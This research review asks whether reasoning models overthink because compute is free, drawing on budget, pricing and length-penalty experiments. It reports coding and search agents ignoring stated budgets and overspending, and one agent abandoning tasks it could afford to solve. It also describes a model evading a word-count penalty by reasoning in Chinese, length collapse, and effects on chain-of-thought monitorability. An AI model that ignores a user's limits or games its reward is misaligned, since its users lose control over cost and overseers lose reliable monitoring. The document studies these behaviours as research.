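Comparing several attempts at the same question can remove the effect of difficulty. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) did this with two models of 1.5 billion parameters, sampling ten attempts at each question in two mathematics benchmarks. They ranked the ten by length and measured accuracy at each rank. Accuracy was highest between the shortest and the fourth-shortest attempt, depending on the model and benchmark, and lower for the longest attempts. The shortest attempt was correct for more than 60% of the questions.

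This comparison holds the question fixed, but an early mistake could still explain both the length and the failure, because a model may write more as it tries to recover. Attempts were also limited to about 8,000 tokens. On the harder benchmark, wrong attempts averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. Many of the wrong attempts probably reached the limit before giving an answer, and some might have succeeded with a higher limit.

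The fairest way to test whether a model should have stopped is to compare accuracy at neighbouring cuts of a single chain, as Guan and colleagues did. The question stays the same, the model wrote the chain without any forcing, and nobody has to pick the best cut in hindsight. Random measurement error should also produce as many apparent rises in accuracy as falls.

Early in the chains, more steps raised accuracy than lowered it. Later, most steps left accuracy unchanged, which is compatible with the free-resource view because those steps did no harm. Among the later steps that did change accuracy, the share that lowered it grew, and in some stretches more steps lowered accuracy than raised it.

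This is the best evidence in these studies that models sometimes think for too long by the standard of their own reward. A model could act on it without an answer key by stopping more readily once its chain reaches those lengths. Guan and colleagues counted the rises and falls at those lengths but didn't report their sizes, so we don't yet know how much accuracy such a rule would preserve. Since most late steps changed nothing, the gain in right answers may be much smaller than the saving in tokens.

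## Experiments that make compute scarce or state its price

If models overthink because tokens are free, they should economize when tokens become scarce. Take the earlier example in which each attempt at a problem succeeds half the time and the model can't check whether it worked. Suppose ten such problems share a limit of 40 attempts. Four attempts at each problem give 9.4 right answers on average, while 20 attempts at each of the first two give only 2. A stated price is a weaker test, because a model that optimizes only for accuracy can ignore the price unless overspending lowers its accuracy.

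### One token allowance for a whole exam

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. In the prompt, they listed every question with its point value, stated one token allowance for the whole exam, and told the model to maximize its total score. The model could take the questions in any order, skip some, or return to them later. When it finished or ran out of tokens, the researchers asked for its answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the allowance.

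They measured effort by splitting each chain of thought wherever the model named a question and counting the tokens until it next named one. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the models. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
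| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used fewer tokens on the later ones. Point values made almost no difference. Fan and colleagues counted a question as covered if the model gave it at least 200 tokens or returned to it. Average coverage for the five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters fell from 80% of the questions in the shortest exams to 40% in the longest. The other two models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, are much stronger but covered even less of the long exams, 23% and 29%.

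Part of this pattern follows from the token limit itself. A model that works through an exam in order until its tokens run out will use none on the last questions, and it will miss more questions on longer exams. Effort will therefore correlate negatively with position even if the model wastes no tokens on the early questions. Working in order is also a reasonable plan if every question is worth the same and the model can't tell which ones need the fewest tokens.

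The neglect of point values is harder to excuse. In one version of the exam, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15. Suppose a model has enough tokens for 8 of 20 such questions, every question takes the same effort, and the model correctly answers any it attempts. It would earn about 64 points on average by answering the first 8, and about 98 by answering the 8 most valuable. The model can see the point values before it starts, so it needs no special insight to do better.

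Fan and colleagues also compared the models' choices with a ranking by points per token. They estimated how many tokens each question needed by giving it to the model by itself, with a limit of 40,960 tokens, and they gave a question no value if the model still got it wrong. In ten-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions that models worked on overlapped with the highest-ranked ones by 59%, which is what chance would produce. They overlapped with the earliest questions by 76%. About a third of all tokens went to questions that the same model had failed when given them individually. The number of tokens a question needs isn't available in advance, so nobody should expect a model to match this ranking, but it should beat chance if its choices depend on the points.

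The order of the questions could greatly affect the score. When easy questions were worth the most, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower (out of 100) with the hard questions first than with the easy ones first. They kept working roughly in order, so they used their tokens on the questions that were hardest and worth least. Most of the open models scored about the same either way, and Qwen3-32B tended to work from the end of the exam when the hard questions came first.

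Telling the models to plan how they used their budget helped them cover more questions but not choose better ones. In 20-question exams, the open models' average coverage rose from 40% to 54%, while the correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that some questions might not be worth attempting raised coverage by 5 percentage points, and a suggestion to recheck answers if any budget remained lowered it slightly.

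Fan and colleagues tested whether the models lost marks by dividing the tokens badly. They compared the exams with an alternative in which the model answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. In five-question exams, the models did 2.6 points better when they divided the allowance themselves. In ten-question exams, the two methods were nearly equal. In 20-question exams, all seven models did worse with the shared allowance, by 5 points on average. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt rather than from how the models divided their tokens.

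The same pattern appeared when the models had to work out what short computer programs would return. They were allowed 3,000 tokens, about three times what they typically used on one question without a tight limit. With 20 questions, 96% to 100% of runs reached the limit. This is budget-filling only in a trivial sense, since a perfect planner would also need every token. With ten questions, which would normally take more than three times the allowance, 12% to 44% of runs stopped before the limit.

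The loss in the longest exams is evidence against the idea that models work out the best use of their compute. But the prompt made the task harder than necessary. It gave the total allowance once, with no running count, and ended with the instruction "Think through each question carefully to maximize your total score." A model that follows this instruction will give the first question its full attention.

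### Agents that can buy better information

An agent decides which actions to take as well as how long to think. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) puts prices on those actions. A keyword search of local files costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, and a deep research tool 260. Each task has a budget, and an agent that exceeds it fails even if its answer is right.

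Wu, Gong and colleagues ran three models under three budgets on the 72 tasks where a search that uses few units is enough to find the answer. The table shows how many units the models spent on average.

| Model | Budget 90 | Budget 240 | Budget 480 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

All three models spent more on the same tasks when given a larger budget. On average, none came close to using the largest budget. Gemini spent about half of it and GPT-5.4 less than a fifth. This resembles the results for token ceilings on single questions, where a higher limit increased token use but did not determine it.

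The extra spending didn't reflect better choices. Gemini bought deep research on 1.4% of the tasks at the two smaller budgets and on 19.4% at the largest, although it never needed to. On average, Sonnet and Gemini also exceeded the smallest budget, which meant failing the task. Some overspending can be a mistake, but an agent that can read the price list and its budget has the information to avoid it.

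GPT-5.4 made the opposite error. Another 115 tasks can't be solved without deep research, and the whole route to the answer costs about 322 units. With a budget of 202, GPT-5.4 rightly never bought the research. With 370, it bought the research in one of the 115 tasks, and with 644, in three. In most of these runs it used no tools. At the two larger budgets, it gave up tasks that it had enough budget to solve.

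Spending units within the limit does not count against success in this benchmark. An agent that optimized only for success would therefore buy deep research whenever it needed it and had enough budget left, and would never exceed the budget. GPT-5.4 failed to buy deep research it needed and had the budget for, and Sonnet and Gemini often exceeded the budget, so none of them behaved like an efficient user of a free resource. Wu, Gong and colleagues ran each task only once per budget, but the errors are too common for chance to explain.

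### A price on every search

A more direct test is to change the price and see whether use falls. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models 500 questions about people, places and other named things, one at a time, with the option of a web search for each. The prompt stated a total budget of $10,000 and a price per search, which the researchers varied from $0 to $10,000. The budget covered a search for every question at $20, 200 searches at $50, and only one at $10,000.

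Most of the models searched less as the price rose, but they still overspent. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B, while Llama and Mistral models hardly reacted to the price. Gemma and another Qwen model often overspent even at prices above $50.

In these runs, the prompt included the number of searches the model had left. Another version gave only the price, the budget and the number of searches so far, so the model had to work out the remainder. For example, a model that had made 150 searches at $50 each had spent $7,500 and could afford 50 more. None of the models controlled their searches in this version, though the calculation is far easier than the problems language models routinely solve. Apparently, they didn't do the calculation unless asked.

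Wu, Lee and colleagues also compared the models' choices with an ideal plan that reserves searches for the questions where they help most. The models did poorly, and their choices got worse as the budget allowed more searches. This comparison is too demanding, because even a perfectly rational searcher would fall short of the ideal plan. The plan uses the results on every question with and without a search, while the models had to decide whether to search on each question before seeing the next.

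The model faced no consequence for going over budget, because the researchers let it continue and discarded the excess searches only in their analysis. Ignoring the price is therefore consistent with the view that the model was rationally using a free resource. To the person who set the budget, however, the model failed to follow a plain limit.

The free-resource view is harder to reconcile with results from Wu, Lee and colleagues, who gave models a free calculator for arithmetic tasks. On word problems with large numbers, two models used it almost every time even though it lowered their scores. Gemma used it for 94% of the problems and got 56% right, compared with 59% when it had no calculator. A small Llama model used it for 97% and got 2% right, compared with 18% when it had no calculator. The Llama model often failed to use the calculator's result properly.

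The models may have had better information than their choices suggest. Wu, Lee and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it would need help with a question. With searches capped at 40% of the questions, Gemma's average score for factual accuracy was 0.67 when it chose which questions to search for and 0.71 when the classifier chose. The gains were modest, and GPT-OSS-120B showed none at that cap. But where the classifier did better, the model already contained some of the information needed for a good decision.

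### A budget counter in a coding agent's prompt

The most striking reports of indifference to cost come from Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets*. Ramp sells spend-management software, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need outside controls on what agents spend. Ramp also describes several results without giving the figures behind them.

Ramp's researchers had GPT-5.4 fix software bugs from a standard benchmark, with a budget of 50,000 tokens per task. They put a live counter in the prompt that showed the tokens used and remaining. They also warned the agent that exceeding the budget would stop the run and fail the task. No agent mentioned the budget in over 14,000 messages from models of several families. Ramp reports that spending, the number of turns and success rates didn't change meaningfully.

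GPT-5.4 might have considered the budget without mentioning it. A model can use information without writing about it, and Ramp couldn't check the reasoning tokens because OpenAI doesn't show them to customers. The unchanged spending is stronger evidence that the agent ignored the budget, since a counter that influenced its decisions should have had some visible effect on how much it used.

Ramp then told the agent that its grade would fall as it used more tokens, and saw no change. The warning gave an agent trying to get the best grade a reason to use fewer tokens. But Ramp only stated the penalty and did not train the model on it, and the model may have already learned that the way to do well on a coding task is to finish it.

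The agent also had a tool for requesting a larger budget, but never used it in over 5,000 turns. This is odd for a model that tries to maximize compute. An agent with an unfinished task and a hard limit ahead should ask for more tokens if it understands its situation, because asking has no penalty and it may fail the task without them.

When the agent reached its limit, Ramp made it choose between continuing with more tokens and ending its work. The agent continued 97% of the time when the prompt presented continuing as the default, and 79% of the time when the wording was neutral. Stopping left the task incomplete, so an agent that cared only about success should have continued every time. An agent that weighed the cost might have stopped sometimes, but its decisions shouldn't have depended on whether the prompt presented continuing as the default.

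Ramp concluded that a separate model should make the decision. It assembled 100 unfinished tasks, half of which the agent would go on to solve if it got more tokens. It had six models act as controllers, giving each the task, the tokens used, the files changed and the tests run. Approving more tokens earned 1 point if the agent then succeeded and 0 if it failed. Refusing earned half a point either way. A controller should therefore approve whenever it estimates the chance of success to be above 50%.

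The controllers made the right choice 49% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ramp writes that four of the six approved "in almost every case", but its accuracy figures imply that all six approved between 53% and 59% of the tasks. When the prompt included a success probability based on perfect foresight, every controller chose correctly every time. That test is very easy, but it shows that the models can apply the scoring rule once they have a usable number.

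Without such a number, a colleague's opinion could sway them. GPT-5.4 Mini was right 98% of the time when the prompt contained good advice and 6% when it contained bad advice. The separate controller removes the agent's stake in its own work but doesn't supply the missing judgement about whether the work is likely to succeed.

### Whether models can track their own spending

To ration compute, a model needs a count of what it has used and an estimate of what it still needs. A program can count the tokens used and put the number in the prompt, but the estimate is harder. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make that estimate.

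The researchers first recorded each model working without a budget limit on tasks such as solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, fixing software bugs and managing a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each recording up to a given turn, showed the model how much it had used so far, and asked it to estimate a range for how much more it would need. The model could also answer that it couldn't finish within the budget.

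On every type of task, every model underestimated the remaining cost more often than it overestimated it. The ranges the models gave missed the true figure about half the time at best, and usually much more often. On bug fixes, Opus's range contained the true figure 30% of the time. The prompt included the amount already used, so missing information about past spending can't explain these errors.

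The models were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their ratings changed sharply only in the last 20% of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

Some of this optimism is reasonable. Four of the five models fixed between 58% and 72% of the bugs, so an agent that has seen no sign of trouble should expect to succeed, even though it will be wrong about the runs that fail. That reasoning doesn't justify Qwen3-235B's optimism on the box-pushing puzzles. It solved only 7% of them, yet its score for predicting success at the first turn is about what it would have got by calling every puzzle feasible.

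Lin and colleagues calculated that a program that stopped each run as soon as the model judged success impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model, and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which was also the most likely to judge success impossible in a run that would have succeeded. These figures come from the recordings, and an agent that had to make such estimates as it worked would use extra tokens and might behave differently.

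Whether the rule is worth using depends on the value of a finished task. Suppose an agent fails 40 out of 100 runs, each failed run costs $1, and stopping early halves this $40 cost but loses 3 tasks that the agent would have finished. The rule is then worth using only if a finished task is worth less than about $7 to the user. An outcome reward would never favour the rule, because losing the 3 tasks lowers the reward and saving $20 doesn't raise it. An agent that keeps working on a task that will probably fail is therefore doing what such a reward encourages, even if it also misjudges its chances.

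A program outside the model can do some of the rationing instead. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search procedure that keeps several lines of work open. The model scores each line by its progress so far. The program tracks r, the share of the budget that remains, and chooses which line to extend, giving each a probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/r.

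Suppose two lines have scores of 0.8 and 0.4. With the full budget left, the exponent is 1, and the program picks the better line two thirds of the time. With a quarter left, the exponent is 4, and it picks the better line 94% of the time. The procedure thus explores widely at first and commits to the most promising line as the budget runs down, without the model having to reason about the budget. Li and colleagues report that on questions requiring several searches, the procedure did better on a small budget than independent parallel attempts did with four times as much.

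### Why a model might ignore a price

One explanation is that the models can't track how many tokens they have used, because a language model produces one token at a time and has no built-in counter. Lawsen offered a similar explanation for some of the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. In Fan and colleagues' exams, a model could easily have reached the token limit without detecting that it was close.

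But a missing counter doesn't fully explain these results. The prompt gave the point values, so a model could have started with the 15-point questions and left the 2-point ones until last without counting tokens. In Wu, Lee and colleagues' experiment, showing models how many searches they had left helped, but most still used too many. Ramp's agents were shown a counter and apparently didn't use it.

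Another explanation is that training gave the models no direct incentive to ration tokens. In the kind of training described at the start, a model attempts each problem separately, and the tokens it uses on one problem don't reduce what it has for the next. Using too many on an early problem therefore never lowers its reward on later ones. Ramp gives "No reward gradient for frugality" as one possible reason for its own results.

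This defends the model but doesn't support the claim that it is optimizing. A model optimizing for the most correct answers would have treated an exam with a shared compute allowance differently from a single question, even if it had never seen such an exam. The models mostly acted as if each question had its own allowance. That looks like a habit that suited their training and didn't change when the conditions did.

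It also limits what we can conclude about misalignment from these results. Under Christiano's definition, a model that knowingly overspends is misaligned only if it could have done otherwise. BAGEN's estimates, the failure to do a simple subtraction and the effect of default wording all suggest that the models lack a dependable skill, rather than that they understand the user's wishes about cost and reject them. The specification gap remains, because the models still don't follow a budget and a price when the user states them.

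If training is the cause, more training should help. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of its task, and its accuracy at judging whether a box-pushing puzzle was still feasible rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability before fine-tuning. The jump could also mean that the model had mainly learned the right answer format and how often runs fail, since its estimates of the remaining cost improved much less. Even after further reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted contained the true cost only 47% of the time.

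The skill didn't transfer well either. Lin and colleagues trained models to make these estimates on one task, and the models kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another. A model that had learned a general sense of what tokens are worth should have done better.

Repeating Fan and colleagues' exams with a live token counter would help separate the explanations. If the models then covered more questions and favoured the valuable ones, much of their apparent indifference would come from not knowing how many tokens they had used. If they still worked through the page in order, as Ramp's results suggest they might, it would mean they had never learned to use that information.

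## Training experiments that put a price on length

Stating a penalty for length in the prompt often has little effect on how much compute a model uses. Developers can also build the penalty into the training reward, so that a long correct answer earns less than a short one. If models overthink because nothing in their training penalized length, adding this penalty should stop them.

A length penalty shortens chains of thought, but this doesn't show that they were long because there was no penalty. A penalty would remove unnecessary tokens whatever their cause. A more informative test is to compare training runs that differ only in the penalty, and to track how length changes in the run without one.

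### How a length penalty changes what training reinforces

Under the penalty that Arora and Zanette proposed in February 2025, a correct answer earns 1 − α·f, where

f = σ((length − mean) / standard deviation).

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same problem. The logistic function, σ, converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

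In the earlier example of four attempts at a problem, one is right after 50 tokens, one is right after 2,000, and two are wrong. The lengths of the two right attempts are one standard deviation below and above their mean, so f is 0.27 for the short one and 0.73 for the long one. The table shows the results for α = 0.2. As before, each attempt's score is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

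| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Score | Reward with penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, 50 tokens | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Wrong (both) | 0 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.60 |

Training still makes both right attempts more likely, but it now favours the short one.

The penalty matters more on easy problems. Suppose all four attempts are right, two using 50 tokens and two using 2,000. Without a penalty, every attempt scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. With the penalty, the short attempts score 0.06 and the long ones −0.06, so training makes the long ones less likely even though they are right. If all four attempts are wrong, they all score 0 with or without the penalty.

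Arora and Zanette tested this on two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's chains of thought, using 3,200 problems and only 100 training steps. Training the 7-billion-parameter model with α at 0.1 cut its responses on MATH-500 from about 4,000 tokens per problem to 2,800 and lowered its accuracy by 1%. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%.

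They also ran the same training with α at 0. Compared with that run, a penalty of 0.2 cut token use by 77% on GSM8K but only 22% on AIME. This fits the calculation above, because a model gets most grade-school problems right every time, and its attempts then differ only in length.

The strength of the penalty depends on the training algorithm as well as on α. GRPO, a popular algorithm, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example with four right attempts, the scores become 1 and −1, and they would still be 1 and −1 if α were 0.002. A penalty meant as a slight preference then affects training about as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. When Arora and Zanette tried this rescaling, the chains shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

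Without such rescaling, a very small length penalty can be enough in theory. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) multiplies the reward by a number γ, slightly below 1, for every token. If γ is 0.99999, the reward for a right answer is 0.9995 after 50 tokens and 0.98 after 2,000. The paper proves, for restricted classes of policies, that when γ is close enough to 1, there is an optimal policy with the shortest average chains among the most accurate policies. In its mathematics experiments, training with the discount shortened answers substantially and matched the accuracy of training without it.

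### The same model with and without a penalty

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, trained models that choose among listed options and give a probability for each. Their reward for a chain of thought is

r = S(after) − S(before) − λ · max(0, length − B).

S measures how good the model's probabilities are before and after it thinks. B is a soft budget. Tokens within it don't affect the reward, but each token beyond it reduces the reward by λ = 0.0001. Generation cannot exceed 4,096 tokens.

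For a choice among named options, their formula for S gives 0.35 for full confidence in the right option and −0.65 for full confidence in a wrong one, a range of 1. A chain that runs to the limit loses 0.10 under a soft budget of 3,072 tokens and 0.36 under a soft budget of 512.

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first three columns of figures come from 2,986 questions like those in the model's training data, with thinking on for every question. The last column comes from DecisionPivot, a test that often requires explicit computation. Most of its questions come in pairs that differ in one detail, and the model has to get both right.

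| Training | Tokens per chain | Chains that finished | Accuracy | DecisionPivot pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 89.5% | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 91.6% | 74.5% | 61.7% |
| Soft budget of 3,072 | 722 | 99.3% | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| Soft budget of 2,048 | 677 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Soft budget of 512 | 511 | 99.7% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

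On DecisionPivot, training without a penalty produced reasoning chains 40% longer than training with the 3,072-token budget. Without the penalty, about a third of the chains failed to finish within 4,096 tokens, compared with about a tenth with the budget.

On the ordinary questions, the penalty removed more than a third of the tokens without reducing accuracy, so those tokens had contributed nothing to the reward. But training without a penalty hardly lengthened the chains, from 1,140 tokens to 1,186. The excess existed before this training began, and without a penalty it remained.

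DecisionPivot shows when the extra tokens are useful. Removing the penalty gained only 1.8 points over the 3,072-token budget, and that difference may partly be chance. The 512-token budget clearly did harm. Under it, a chain of 2,500 tokens loses about 0.2, so thinking for that long is worthwhile only if it improves S by about a fifth of its range.

Zhuang and colleagues also replaced S with random noise in tests on an earlier version of the model. Nearly every chain still finished as long as they kept the length penalty. So the penalty can train a model to stop without teaching it anything about when its answer is right.

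Before reinforcement learning, Zhuang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model failed to finish 54% of its chains on DecisionPivot, often because it got stuck repeating itself. Training with the 3,072-token budget raised its accuracy on those questions by 7.3 points. Here the penalty mostly repaired a malfunction rather than discouraging a sensible use of a free resource. They didn't report training this model without a penalty, so we can't tell how many of the loops would have disappeared anyway.

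### Imitation and the averaging of scores

Arora and Zanette found that chains became shorter even with α at 0, when length carried no penalty. They suggest this happened because the models had learned only by imitating R1 and had never been trained with reinforcement learning, but add that their training problems may have been too easy. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning without a length penalty made small models more efficient, and that adding a penalty shortened their answers further.

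If imitation is the explanation, these models learned some of their excess length from a teacher, and an outcome reward removed part of it. The outcome reward could have this effect because very long chains are more likely to hit a limit or lose a right answer, so successful attempts are shorter on average. The penalty's further 77% reduction in length on GSM8K came from excess that remained after the outcome reward. Imitation also doesn't explain why R1's own chains became long.

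The training algorithm could be that reason. GRPO averages each attempt's contribution over its own tokens. If two wrong attempts both score −1, each token gets a push of −0.001 in a 1,000-token attempt but only −0.0001 in a 10,000-token one. This weaker penalty per token could teach a model to write longer answers when it's failing. Among right attempts, tokens in short ones get a stronger positive push, which could favor shorter answers.

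Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, provide a useful test. Their main comparison runs divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, which gives every token with the same score the same push and so removes this bias. They then add a penalty called ALP to otherwise matched runs:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β · length · max(share of attempts that are correct, 1/G).

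G is the number of attempts at the problem, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is strongest on problems the model usually gets right.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without prior reinforcement learning, with and without a length penalty. On AIME 2024, the model trained without the penalty used over 12,000 tokens per problem and got 19.5% right. The model trained with the best penalty setting used about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. The averaging bias can't explain the longer chains, because neither run had it.

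The accuracy gain is less certain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems and Nohara and colleagues picked the best of several penalty settings after seeing the results. For another model, Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty did as well as the best penalty setting or slightly better. But across three models and two kinds of task, they often found that accuracy rose with length up to a point and then levelled off or fell.

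They attribute the fall in accuracy to inconsistency. As chains got longer, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but individual answers also differed from that answer more often. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of two problems. With short chains, all ten answers to the first problem are right, but only four answers to the second are right and the other six agree on the same wrong answer. With long chains, six answers to each problem are right. The most common answer is now right on both problems instead of one, but the share of right answers has fallen from 70% to 60%.

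A deployer who samples many answers and takes the most common one might therefore want longer chains than a user who gets a single answer. But an outcome reward scores each answer separately. If the test results also hold on the training problems, the run without a length penalty learned a policy that earned less training reward than one with shorter chains would have.

### Halving the length without a penalty

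In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues at ByteDance (2026) blamed sampling methods for overthinking. They left the reward unchanged and instead altered how the model generates some of its attempts.

Ordinary sampling extends a single chain of reasoning one token at a time. SAGE works on several partial chains at once and extends each by a whole reasoning step. It keeps the chains whose tokens have the highest average probability under the model, and accepts a chain as soon as its reasoning ends. With an earlier version that searched token by token, a distilled 7-billion-parameter model got 92% of 100 MATH-500 problems right using 2,609 tokens per answer, compared with 84% and 3,419 tokens under ordinary sampling. The search used more compute overall because it kept four chains going at once.

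Huang and colleagues used SAGE for two of every eight attempts during training so that the model would learn to produce short chains without the search. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.4% | 5,640 | 67.3% | 18,342 |
| GSPO | 94.6% | 4,342 | 66.2% | 14,082 |
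| GSPO with SAGE | 94.4% | 2,753 | 66.0% | 9,183 |

On AIME 2025, the model used half as many tokens, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, or less than half a problem out of 30. Almost half of the token saving came from GSPO alone, without SAGE.

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. Their results do show that models assign high probability to short, correct chains of reasoning that ordinary sampling often misses. The results also fit Wei and colleagues' point about accidental correlations, because SAGE adds short attempts that are right more often, so training reinforces brevity instead of rechecking.

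Training can therefore shorten chains without a penalty, but this training still put some pressure on length. It allowed only 8,192 tokens per attempt, less than half of what Qwen3-8B had averaged on AIME 2025, and an attempt that ran out of tokens before answering couldn't earn the reward. This limit may explain much of the reduction in tokens under plain GSPO.

### What a cap does during training

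*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a token limit as its only length penalty. Any answer over the limit received no reward, even if it was correct. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, this training shortened answers from DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model by over 70%.

The length dropped quickly at first and then rose again until the model was, as the paper describes it, making full use of the target budget. Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to budget-filling, and its result is what the free-resource view predicts when more tokens still help.

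The rise depended on which problems the model trained on. Liu and colleagues replaced problems where either all or none of the model's attempts earned the reward. Without this filter, the average length settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. The filter leaves problems of intermediate difficulty, where extra thinking is most likely to matter. It also lets in harder problems as the model improves, so some of the rise may reflect a change in the problems rather than longer chains on the same ones.

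Zhuang and colleagues found much weaker growth. On ordinary questions, raising the soft budget sixfold, from 512 to 3,072 tokens, lengthened the average chain by only 41%. Together, the two studies suggest that training pushes a model towards its cap on problems where more thinking still helps and has much less effect on other problems. To test this properly, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same fixed set of problems under different caps.

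### What can go wrong

A badly designed length penalty can make a model much less accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a published reward that adds a term for length to the usual reward for correctness. Compared with training on correctness alone, this reward cut the average answer on MATH-500 from 536 tokens to 291 and accuracy from 78.2% to 63.4%. The reward kept rising during training as the answers shrank. Wang and colleagues call this length collapse and say the model was reduced to reciting memorized answers.

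They also tried ALP, the penalty in Nohara and colleagues' experiments. This time, both the reward and the length fell steeply.

One possible cause is that ALP also penalizes wrong answers. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem fail. An outcome reward gives them equal scores, so the model learns nothing. ALP gives the best score to the shortest failure, which teaches the model to give up quickly. If GRPO then rescales the scores, even a tiny penalty has a strong effect. Arora and Zanette's reward avoids this because it applies the penalty only to correct answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* notes that earlier work found penalizing only correct answers more stable, but describes the reason as an open question.

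Wang and colleagues' own solution also rewards brevity only when the answer is right. They trained a separate model to grade how concise a solution is, taking into account repetition and irrelevant steps, instead of counting tokens. Compared with plain GRPO, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 8.1% and cut its tokens by 19.9%. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the developers of Light-R1 limited the reward for shortening to keep answers from collapsing early in training.

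Even a stable length penalty can reduce the tokens spent on problems that need them. Zhuang and colleagues grouped DecisionPivot questions by how many thinking tokens their 4-billion-parameter model had used on them before reinforcement learning. With a soft budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on questions that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on those that had taken between 2,048 and 4,095. A budget of 3,072 tokens reduced that loss to 4.2 points. Average accuracy across all the questions would hide most of the difference between these groups.

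Liu and colleagues argue that poor training methods cause much of the accuracy loss in such experiments. At the start of training, all 16 attempts at nearly half of the problems received no reward, mostly because the attempts exceeded the length limit, so the model had little to learn from. The standard algorithm also ignored many updates to rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. After Liu and colleagues fixed these flaws, the model recovered its accuracy on AIME 2024 and kept its shorter answers. A drop in accuracy after training with a length penalty is therefore weak evidence that the missing tokens were necessary.

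Shorter chains may also be less useful to people who read them for signs of misbehaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes two earlier studies of this risk. One predicted that length penalties make chains harder to monitor and confirmed it, but only in toy tasks. The other found no consistent effect from a penalty on word count, though its models learned to cheat by reasoning in Chinese. (Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have missed most of the text.)

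The 2026 paper compares three ways of applying length pressure across three reasoning models. It measures monitorability and faithfulness, testing the latter by whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. As the paper's title indicates, the harm isn't universal. This is somewhat reassuring, but a developer who relies on monitoring would still need to check each model after training it to be brief.

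### What this means for the two views

The lack of a length penalty better explains why unnecessary tokens survive training than where they come from. Without a penalty, chains got shorter in Arora and Zanette's distilled models and stayed about the same length in Zhuang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model. An outcome reward doesn't reliably make chains longer, but it often provides no incentive to shorten them, and a length penalty adds that incentive.

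When a penalty shortens chains and accuracy holds, a defender of the free-resource view can say only that the removed tokens were harmless. The view is stronger where a penalty lowers accuracy, as with the 512-token budget on DecisionPivot, because the long chains helped the model answer correctly and a model trained only to be right should keep them. The view is weakest if a penalty raises accuracy, as it seems to have done for Qwen3-4B-Base, because training without the penalty then failed to maximize even the reward it used.

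The specification gap can be easy to narrow, which supports the specification-gap view. Arora and Zanette needed about 20 hours of training on eight GPUs or fewer. But a penalty based only on token count can create another specification gap. A model that gives up early on hard problems to save tokens is also following its reward, and its users would probably mind that more than a long answer to 2 plus 3.

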